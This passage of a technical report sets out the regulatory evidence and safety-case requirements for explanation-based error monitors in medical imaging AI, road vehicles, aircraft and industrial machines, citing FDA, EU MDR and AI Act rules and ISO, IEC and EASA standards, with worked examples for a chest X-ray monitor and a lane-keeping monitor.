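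Tests that use prepared images can also leave out part of the task. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators used ultrasound on the same five patients. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and its advice did not improve the operators' biopsy recommendations. Tests of people working with a model should therefore include those who produce the images as well as those who read them.

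Dividing cases between the model and clinicians might improve accuracy more than any display of explanations. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* studied chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. Having the model read each X-ray first and pass uncertain cases to physicians was more accurate than either alone. Tests of an explanation meant to improve accuracy should include this confidence-based division of cases as a comparison.

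A test for drivers should measure whether they take over in time, how often they take over needlessly and how long they look away from the road. A test for plant operators should inject faults and attacks into a simulator and record whether the operators isolate the right component. The ratings that Fung and colleagues collected from seven practitioners measure perceived usefulness, which may differ from performance during an attack.

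One session may also be too short to show the effects of routine use. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which endoscopists became worse at finding lesions unaided after routine use of AI. A longer trial could test for this with occasional sessions without the model. It could also show whether people stop reading the explanations after weeks in which the model is nearly always right.

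## Evidence required for medical devices

None of the main US, EU or international texts on medical AI requires a device to explain its outputs with an attribution map, accepts such a map as evidence that an output is correct, or sets a specific test of how well explanations detect errors. But the general rules on validation still apply, so a manufacturer that claims its explanation-based check catches wrong outputs has to show that it does so in the intended use.

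The evidence required therefore depends on what the manufacturer claims the explanation does. If radiologists can switch on a heatmap, the manufacturer has to show that they understand it and that it does not mislead them. For an alarm that sends films to a second reader, the manufacturer also has to measure recall and the false alarm rate. If the model would be too risky to release without the alarm, the evidence has to cover the model, the alarm and the second reading together.

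### Binding rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices under a federal statute and its own regulations, both of which are binding. Its guidance documents are not binding, and "should" in them means that the FDA recommends something but does not require it.

The FDA's quality system rules are binding and require manufacturers to validate a device's design, which includes testing it under real or simulated conditions of use. If the design includes an error alarm, the manufacturer has to validate the alarm too. Since February 2026, these rules have mostly consisted of an international standard, ISO 13485, which the FDA considers substantially similar to its earlier requirements.

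The FDA can set binding requirements, called special controls, for a whole type of moderate-risk (class II) device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists a recent example, an order on software that analyses images from swallowed camera capsules. The order's special controls address risks including algorithm failure and false positives.

Software that alerts clinicians to urgent images, such as chest X-rays, falls under 21 CFR 892.2080. The manufacturer must test it under a protocol written in advance, with enough cases from important groups of patients and types of equipment to calculate confidence intervals for each. The regulation defines this software as not highlighting any specific location in the original image, so a visible heatmap could move a product out of this category. An explanation that only triggers an alarm in the background might not.

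Software that directs a reader's attention to parts of an image falls under 21 CFR 892.2070, which requires evidence that the software improves the reader's performance. This is the closest US law comes to requiring proof that a heatmap helps. A heatmap could meet this requirement by helping readers find disease, even if it did not help them notice the model's mistakes.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

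The most detailed US advice is in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), a draft that may change before it is final. The FDA gave finalising it second-tier priority for fiscal 2026. It was still a draft on 1 October 2026, when the agency made it a top priority for the next 12 months, as Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

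The FDA draft defines validation as objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements for its intended use. Machine-learning engineers often call the data they use to tune a model "validation" data, but the draft advises against this usage in submissions. A threshold chosen on such data is therefore not yet validated in the FDA's sense.

For performance validation, the draft recommends testing the device on data kept separate from development and reporting results both overall and for relevant groups. The FDA mentions differences in healthcare setting, input device, sex and age as possible sources of bias. Results for each hospital are especially important for an explanation-based check, because the relation between attribution and error can reverse between hospitals.

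Usability evaluation covers failures in which the software works but people misread or overlook it. The draft lists heatmaps and alert thresholds among the elements users may be able to configure. It recommends that manufacturers describe who can change each setting, what training that person needs, whether the change affects one patient or a whole hospital network, and how it could influence decisions. If users can switch off a heatmap or raise a threshold, the manufacturer should test the device with the heatmap on and off, and at both ends of the threshold range.

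The draft defines transparency as making important information both accessible and understandable. A clear statement of how often the monitor misses errors would meet this definition, but a heatmap that readers misinterpret would not. The draft also acknowledges that models can rely on correlations with no plausible biological basis. This is a good reason to search for spurious cues before release, but it does not mean that every output needs an explanation.

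After release, changes in scanners, patients or other inputs can reduce a device's performance without users noticing. If a manufacturer relies on monitoring to control this risk, the draft recommends that the submission include the monitoring plan. The plan should cover how the manufacturer will collect and analyse data, correct problems and inform users. Binding rules require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, but they do little about silent failures because a hospital can report only the errors it has noticed.

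The evidence required is less settled for devices that use generative AI, for example to produce written explanations. The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper in August asking for comments on how to evaluate and monitor these devices, and Taylor reports that draft guidance on generative AI is another priority.

### Changing a threshold after release

A threshold that works at one hospital may need adjusting at another. A US manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, however, federal law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission.

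The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance, unlike the broader draft on AI devices. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that it is not legally enforceable. A plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Changes may be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals.

A monitor's threshold seems well suited to such a plan, because it is a single number with a measurable effect. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the estimated probability of error exceeds 0.25. The plan could let the manufacturer choose a threshold between 0.15 and 0.35 for each hospital, using 1,000 labelled local films to set it and another 1,000 to test it. The new threshold would take effect only if the monitor caught at least 70% of errors and raised alarms on no more than 5% of correct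 outputs.

If the model is wrong on 5% of films, the local test would contain only about 50 errors. An observed recall of 76% would have a 95% interval of about 63% to 86%. The plan has to specify whether that is precise enough or the hospital must label more films. It also has to specify a fallback in case no permitted threshold passes, such as sending every positive finding to a second reader.

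The manufacturer could instead ask the FDA to authorise the whole range as a setting that hospitals can adjust. It would then need to show before release that the device is safe across the range and that hospital staff can choose a suitable value.

Replacing the explanation method is a larger change, because a new method can give different results for the same model and may need a new threshold. A plan could include a specific replacement and tests for it, but a plan that allowed any "improved explanation" would be too vague to assess.

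### When clinicians can review the basis

In one situation, an explanation can affect whether US law treats software as a medical device. Since 2016, the law has excluded some software that gives recommendations to clinicians. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA revised its non-binding guidance on this exclusion in January 2026.

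The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a program that reads chest X-rays is a medical device however well it explains its outputs. Software that recommends a drug based on a patient's records might qualify for the exclusion. The FDA's guidance recommends a plain description of the software's inputs, logic, underlying data and clinical validation. A list of Shapley values alone would probably not be enough, because it shows how much each feature contributed but not why the recommendation makes medical sense.

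The legal condition requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but does not require that their review catch errors. A manufacturer could therefore meet it with information that, like the explanations in the JAMA trial, does little to prevent mistakes.

### How two EU laws combine

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, requires clinical evidence that a device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. It also requires manufacturers to reduce risks in a set order, first by making the design safer, then by adding protective measures such as alarms, and finally by giving warnings and training. A monitor that holds back a doubtful output is a protective measure, while a heatmap that a reader has to interpret is closer to a warning. A manufacturer that relied on a heatmap alone would therefore need to explain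 why it could not use a safer design or an alarm.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if the MDR requires an independent body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it has been settled since the political agreement of May 2026 that such devices must comply with both laws. The table shows how the duties fit together.

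| Subject | MDR | AI Act | Evidence for a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Clinical evidence that the device performs as intended | Appropriate and consistent accuracy, with the metrics stated in the instructions | Recall and false alarms at the released threshold |
| Human oversight | Design that reduces errors by the intended users | Users can detect anomalies, stay aware of over-reliance and override the output | A test of what readers do after an alarm |
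| Logging | No general duty to log each output | Automatic records of relevant events, kept for at least six months | Score, threshold, software version and alarm for each case |
| Information for users | Intended purpose, performance and remaining risks | Accuracy, limitations and how to interpret outputs | Known types of missed error and the meaning of an alarm |
| After release | Surveillance and clinical follow-up | A plan for collecting performance data throughout the system's life | Regular checks of cases with and without alarms |

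The AI Act comes closest to requiring an explanation in its rules on user information. The instructions must describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". A device without such features can comply if users can still interpret its outputs and use them properly. The human oversight rules mention tools for interpreting outputs, but a validated confidence score or alarm could serve the same purpose. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, but this right applies to a separate list of uses, including emergency patient triage, and not to medical devices in general.

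The 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also clarifies that a safety component is one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people. A monitor meant to stop false diagnoses fits this definition, but a heatmap that only assists the user may not. The distinction matters little when the diagnostic software is already high-risk, but it could matter when a manufacturer adds an AI monitor to a device that has no other AI, such as an infusion pump.

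### When the EU duties apply

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. One reason was a delay in the technical standards. A device that follows the EU's harmonised standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline updated in October 2026, only one of these standards, on quality management, was available by that month. Manufacturers therefore still have no harmonised standard on accuracy or human oversight.

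A manufacturer that lawfully sells the first unit of a device model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. Retraining the diagnostic AI or adding an explanation-based alarm could count as a significant change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

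The AI Act has a rough equivalent of the US change control plan. Its definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned in the original conformity assessment. A manufacturer that wants to adjust a threshold at each hospital should therefore describe the permitted range and tests in that assessment, and also has to check whether the MDR requires separate approval.

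The overlap between the two laws may shrink. The European Parliament and Council have told the European Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties can be limited because product law already provides equal protection. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further by revising the MDR and moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act's product list where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. The 2026 amendment has already moved machinery there.

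Germany's TÜV association, whose members test and certify products, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a proposal would take medical devices out of the AI Act. The proposal was still under debate in September 2026, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Until it becomes law, manufacturers have to plan for August 2028.

### International principles

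The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published ten non-binding principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. They build on principles that the US, Canadian and British regulators issued in 2021. The 2025 principles call for test data independent of the training data, tests in clinically relevant conditions, clear information for users and monitoring after release.

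One principle concerns how well clinicians and AI perform together. A monitor with high recall would do poorly by this standard if radiologists dismissed most of its correct alarms. In 2024, the same three national regulators published separate transparency principles, which include a model's logic in the information to give users "when available". Manufacturers can therefore follow the principles without explaining each output.

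### An evidence table for a chest X-ray monitor

The following example applies these duties to an invented product. The software reports pneumothorax on chest X-rays, and its monitor combines the model's confidence with a score from an attribution map. If the monitor raises an alarm, a second radiologist reads the film before the report goes out. Each hospital reads 200 films a day, the model is wrong on 10 of them, and the second radiologist can reread 20.

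The manufacturer has to justify the limits in the table, which no regulator set, based on the harm an error could cause and the time available for review. For example, a false alarm rate of 5% means 9.5 false alarms a day among 190 correct outputs. Even if the monitor caught all ten errors, the second radiologist would have to reread only about 20 films a day.

| Claim | Test | Comparator | Acceptance limit | Action on failure | Monitoring after release |
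|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches wrong outputs | Frozen threshold at three new hospitals, with 300 false and 300 missed findings confirmed by CT | The model without a monitor | Lower end of the 95% interval for recall is at least 70% for each type of error | Do not rely on the monitor to control risk | Check all alarms and 200 random films without alarms each month |
| The map improves the alarm | The same cases, with and without the map's score | Confidence plus disagreement between altered images | At least 5 points more recall at the same false alarm rate, with a 95% interval above zero | Release the simpler monitor | Repeat the comparison every year on newly labelled films |
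| The hospital can handle the alarms | A 30-day silent trial at each hospital | Capacity to reread 20 films a day | Alarms on no more than 5% of correct outputs | Choose a new threshold and repeat the recall test on new cases | Investigate if the weekly average exceeds 20 alarms a day |
| The monitor works for all intended patients | Results by hospital, X-ray machine, patient position, age and sex | Overall recall | Recall of at least 60% in every group with 50 or more errors | Send all films from that group to a second reader, or exclude it from the intended use | Review errors by group every six months |
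| The map depends on the trained model | Randomise the weights and recompute the map's score | Scores from the trained model | Rank correlation between −0.2 and 0.2 | Replace the explanation method | Repeat after every model update |
| Showing the map helps radiologists respond to alarms | A randomised study with radiologists | The same alarm without a map | Fewer wrong final reports than with the alarm alone | Keep the alarm and hide the map | Record how often a second reading changes the report, and whether the change was right |

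The monitor would have to catch at least 226 of the 300 errors of each type to meet the first limit. Anatomical enrichment would probably fail the second test, since it added almost nothing to the baseline scores at any of the three sites Chapagai and colleagues studied. The manufacturer could still release an alarm based on confidence and disagreement if that alarm passed the other applicable tests.

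Monitoring after release takes longer to produce a clear result. If the monitor catches 75% of errors, about 1.4% of the films without an alarm contain an error. By checking 200 such films a month, a hospital would find about 33 missed errors in a year, which would place recall between roughly 68% and 81%. The hospital could overlook a sharp drop in recall in a single month because the monthly sample is so small. The manufacturer should also track the number of alarms and any shift in confidence scores or explanations, and have more films labelled if any of these changes.

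## Evidence required for vehicles, aircraft and industrial machines

A hospital can send a doubtful X-ray to a second reader, but a car or robot often has to respond to an alarm by itself within a second or two. Engineers therefore treat the machine's monitor as part of the safety system, with its own requirements. The main standards do not require attribution maps, and a map alone meets none of the monitor's requirements. A developer who wants to rely on an explanation-based check must use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that the check detects dangerous errors in time and does not fail together with the model.

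### The duties of a monitor

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. Under ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard, such as a car drifting out of its lane, by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. The rating gives an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial equipment, has safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. If a machine's safety depends on a monitor, the monitor generally has to meet the level assigned to the hazard it guards against.

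The monitor also has a time limit. In ISO 26262, the fault-tolerant time interval runs from the start of a fault to the moment when it could cause a hazardous event if nothing intervened. Detection and reaction have to fit inside it:

detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

The last duty is to show that components are independent. ISO 26262 lets a developer split a strict requirement between two components only if no single cause is likely to disable both. For example, two components developed to ASIL B can together meet an ASIL D goal.

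### Why a statistical detector fits poorly

A conventional diagnostic tests for a known fault. A 16-bit checksum, for example, misses a random corruption of the data about once in 65,536 cases, regardless of driving conditions. An explanation-based check has no such fixed miss rate, because its recall depends on which errors the model makes, and these change with the road, the weather and the model version.

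IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures and controls software mistakes mainly through rules for developing the software. A neural network's errors suit neither approach. The same image usually produces the same error each time, so the errors are not random, but developers cannot trace them to a faulty line of code. Valentin's *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2022) attributes part of the difficulty to traditional certification's need to examine every path through a program, which is infeasible for a network with millions of unstructured intermediate values. He proposes relying on safer model design and on detecting errors during operation. His detection methods include uncertainty estimates and detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but not attribution maps.

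The hardware targets still indicate how reliable a monitor would need to be. For equipment in continuous use, SIL 2 allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose a network makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours. A monitor that caught 90% of these errors would miss one per 10,000 hours, which is 100 times the limit. To reach the target, it could miss at most one error in 1,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing it on about 3,000 independent errors without a miss. If the developer waited for these errors to occur naturally, collecting them would take about three million hours of operation.

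The time limit is also hard to apply, because it runs from the moment a fault occurs. A sensor breaks at a particular moment, but a network that has learned a spurious cue is defective from the day of its release. For such a network, the limit has to run from when the car encounters a situation in which the defect matters.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when a camera network fails to recognise an overturned lorry. An explanation-based check could be relevant to both standards because it might detect corrupted weights, which are a malfunction, or reliance on a spurious cue, which is a design insufficiency. Neither standard requires a system to explain its outputs. ISO 26262 calls for mechanisms that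 detect faults and bring the car to a safe state in time. Under ISO 21448, developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and keep watching for new ones after release.

The main text on AI in cars is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less international agreement than a full standard. In the August 2024 draft, ISO acknowledges that AI varies too much and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document therefore concentrates on how to build a safety argument for a particular project. It also covers AI used as a safety mechanism, so a second neural network used to check the attribution maps needs a safety argument too.

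The draft lists attention and saliency maps in an informative annex, which contains no requirements. They appear among safety measures for training, while environment monitoring has a separate heading, which suggests that the drafters saw maps mainly as a development tool. The placement does not rule out runtime use, because the same list includes confidence calibration, which affects a model in operation. A separate chapter covers measures during operation, including technical safeguards, data collection from cars in use and periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument. ISO had listed a proposed second part with general requirements, but in March 2026 its stage code was that of an abandoned proposal.

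UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products now in its third edition (2023), requires a safety case but leaves the choice of technology to the developer. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that can show a claim in the safety case to be false. For a monitor, one indicator could be the number of lane departures without an alarm per million kilometres. An explanation can serve as evidence in the safety case, but the developer has to show what it proves.

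### Aircraft

Existing aviation software standards assume that engineers write down requirements and then build software to meet them. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, describes these standards as insufficient for systems whose behaviour comes from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, has gone furthest in saying what might fill the gap. In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which sets out objectives for applicants but is not yet definitive guidance. Several of them concern explanations and monitoring:

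| Objective | What the applicant should do | What an explanation-based check could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-03 | Document methods that meet the need for explanations | A saliency map, which EASA names as an example for computer vision |
| EXP-04 | Give an indication of confidence in the output, based on measurements or quantified uncertainty | A score, if tests show that it predicts errors |
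| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the specified range and distribution | A supplement to direct monitoring of the inputs |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits | Little, since this concerns the outputs themselves |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays at the specified level | An alarm threshold on the score |
| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Record the monitoring results and the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards | A record of scores, with the images needed to recompute the maps |

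EASA separates explanations for engineers, authorities and accident investigators from those for pilots and air traffic controllers. Explanations for engineers should help them find remaining bias and unintended behaviour. Those for pilots and controllers must, among other things, be understandable, relevant and timely. EASA notes that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not increase a user's trust. Trust should not rise when a system malfunctions, so developers should not judge an error-detection display by whether it makes pilots trust the system more.

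These objectives may become part of binding rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) to align aviation with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second proposal will link the specifications to existing aviation rules, and that the assurance required will depend on the AI's authority and its effect on safety. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds advanced automation in which the human may be remote or absent. Both texts were still proposals when EASA (2026) described them in a paper for a September conference.

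According to the September paper, an AI-based tool that an aviation organisation uses in its own work may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on unverified output in a safety-related task. By the same reasoning, an attribution map that only suggests which spurious cue to test needs less evidence than one that determines whether a pilot sees an alarm.

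### Industrial machines

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct software faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a later technical report on AI in functional safety, sorts AI technology into classes. Developers can apply existing safety standards to Class I. Other classes need additional methods or have no known set of sufficient methods. The report discusses explainability as a property that affects risk, and describes designs in which a conventional supervisory system keeps the AI within safe limits. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been working on the TS 22440 specifications, which would.

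A plant operator might use attributions to look for a manipulated sensor after an alarm, while a conventional controller closes the valve when pressure exceeds a fixed limit. The evidence that the controller is safe would not depend on the accuracy of the attributions.

### Attribution-based confidence in a safety case

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote the most detailed published guide to putting an explanation-based guard into a safety case, as a set of templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their safety cases consist of claims, evidence and arguments that connect the two. They also record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. For example, a monitor might sometimes take too long to finish its check. The developer then has to answer the doubt, perhaps by simplifying the monitor, or make a weaker claim.

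The template surrounds a machine-learning sensor with three guards. An environment guard detects conditions the system was not designed for, a health guard detects signs of trouble in the model itself, and a behaviour guard detects abnormal inputs or outputs. Several guards are needed because most safety mechanisms address only one weakness of a neural network, as Houben and colleagues observe. Bloomfield and colleagues use no machine learning in their example's guards, because the guards need stronger assurance than the sensor and a learned guard might be impossible to verify.

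Bloomfield and colleagues suggest attribution-based confidence as a health guard. The method alters the features with the highest attributions and measures how often the model's label stays the same. They argue that this gives a conservative estimate of how stable the label would be if every feature had the same chance of being altered. They add that the estimate assumes the attributions are accurate, an assumption the developer would have to justify.

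If that assumption is wrong, a fragile output can look stable. Suppose a model has two features, and replacing the first with its baseline value always changes the label, while replacing the second never does. If each feature had a 50% chance of replacement, the label would survive half the time. An accurate attribution gives all the weight to the first feature, so the guard always replaces it and reports a confidence of 0, which is conservative because it is below 0.5. If a faulty method gives the first feature only 10% of the weight, the guard replaces it 10% of the time, so the label survives 90% of the time and the guard reports 0.9.

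Applied to this guard, the template could produce an argument like the following:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The attributions identify the features that matter most | Randomisation and deletion tests on this model, plus tests that alter features with low attribution | A feature with low attribution changes the label |
| Low confidence accompanies wrong outputs | Recall and false alarms on labelled errors | The model makes stable but wrong predictions |
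| The guard finishes in time | Worst-case timing on the machine's own computer | The number of altered inputs is too large |
| The guard and the model do not fail together | Fault injection, with the rate of joint failures | Both use the same weights and camera image |
| Another guard detects unfamiliar conditions | Separate tests in those conditions | The two guards miss the same cases |

The last claim is necessary because an unfamiliar input can produce a stable output. If a driving model misclassifies a carnival float as a lorry, it may make the same error after small changes to the image. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that attribution-based confidence is unsuitable as an environment guard and should be used only alongside other guards.

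They say the confidence values correspond to probabilities, so developers can compare them between models and need no new calibration after retraining. But a value of 0.9 means that 90% of the altered inputs kept their label, which is different from a 90% chance that the label is right. A retrained model could make more errors that persist when the input is altered, so the developer would still have to measure recall again at the same threshold.

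### What SAFEXPLAIN built

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from 2022 to 2025, tried to combine explainable AI with functional safety in working systems. According to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *SAFEXPLAIN*, two of its main aims were to develop ways of explaining whether a prediction can be trusted and to design safety architectures for different uses of deep learning, from less to more critical.

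According to AIKO, the space company that led one of the case studies, the project worked on autonomous navigation for spacecraft, pedestrian detection and avoidance for cars, and obstacle detection for trains. The partners moved all three applications to the same embedded computer, the NVIDIA Orin. CORDIS, the EU's research portal, reports that they also looked for settings that would let machine-learning software run with guaranteed response times. Such guarantees matter for explanation-based checks because an explanation that usually takes 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes two seconds could miss its deadline.

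insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (July 2025) reported that a smaller demonstration of the common software was available and that full demonstrators and test suites for all three fields were due that September. AIKO says the partners validated their guidelines, libraries and tools in the case studies.

The published descriptions mostly cover architecture, tools and demonstrators. They are evidence that engineers can build explanations and monitors into an embedded safety system. A manufacturer that wanted to rely on a similar monitor would also need to know its recall, false alarm rate and worst-case delay, with and without the explanations.

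### A safety argument for a lane-keeping monitor

In a hypothetical example, a neural network steers a car on a motorway using camera images. The hazard is that the car leaves its lane. An environment guard checks for poor light, rain and low image contrast. A health guard computes a SmoothGrad map for each image, as ThirdEye does, and raises an alarm when the map changes abnormally. A behaviour guard compares the steering command with the car's position in the lane, measured by a separate sensor. If any guard raises an alarm, a conventional controller takes over the steering and uses the separate sensor to keep the car in its lane as it slows down.

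The developer first has to calculate the time available. Suppose the car has 0.9 metres of space on each side, a wrong command accelerates it sideways at a, and the backup controller can counter this with an acceleration b in the other direction. If the backup takes over after t seconds, the total drift is

½at² + (at)²/(2b)

The first term is the drift before the backup takes over, and the second is the drift while the backup stops the sideways movement. With a = 0.5 and b = 2 metres per second squared, the car stays in its lane if t is at most 1.7 seconds. With a = 1, the limit is 1.1 seconds.

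ThirdEye evaluates windows of about one second and needed roughly 0.26 seconds per image without a graphics processor. An error at the start of a window might therefore take 1.26 seconds to trigger an alarm. That leaves about 0.4 seconds to switch controllers in the first case, but the alarm would come too late in the second case. Warnings often came earlier in the simulator, but the safety argument also has to cover sudden errors.

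The next table sets out the claims about the health guard and its place in the system, with the published evidence for each:

| Claim | Published evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The maps depend on the trained network | Gradient maps of image classifiers changed when researchers randomised the weights | Partly supported; repeat on the steering network |
| The maps show which image regions affect steering | SmoothGrad was near chance at showing the effect of single pixels in image classifiers | Open for regions and for steering |
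| The guard detects most lane departures | ThirdEye caught 88% of failures in its later evaluation | Supported in one simulator, not on real roads |
| Alarms come early enough | Most simulated failures had a warning up to three seconds ahead | Open for sudden errors and for the car's own computer |
| False alarms are rare enough | ThirdEye's published threshold implies about 180 an hour | Contradicted at that threshold |
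| The guard catches errors that the other guards miss | A deep ensemble did better than ThirdEye, but the study did not test them together | Open |
| The guard does not fail together with the network | Both use the same weights and image | Open |
| Another guard detects unfamiliar conditions | SelfOracle, which examines only the camera image, did well in extreme weather | Supported in the same simulator |
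| The backup controller keeps the car in its lane | None from research on explanations | Needs conventional analysis and track tests |

With this evidence, the developer should not assign any of the required risk reduction to the health guard. If the hazard is rated ASIL D, ISO 26262 allows the behaviour guard and backup controller to carry the full ASIL D requirement, while the developer builds the health guard under ordinary quality management. The health guard could still be useful, for example by recording abnormal maps for engineers to investigate. But its false alarms would have to be rare enough not to cause new hazards, such as needless braking on a motorway.

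If the developer later wanted to credit the health guard with catching errors, it would need a large test. Suppose the other guards miss 1% of the network's dangerous errors and the developer wants to show that the health guard catches at least 90% of those. The health guard would have to catch about 30 such errors without a miss to give 95% confidence, and collecting those 30 would take about 3,000 dangerous errors in total. A direct test that the whole system misses no more than one dangerous error in 1,000 would need the same number. Testing each guard separately would take far fewer errors, but the developer would have to show that the guards miss errors independently. They might not, because worn lane markings, for example, could mislead the camera and the separate lane sensor at the same time.
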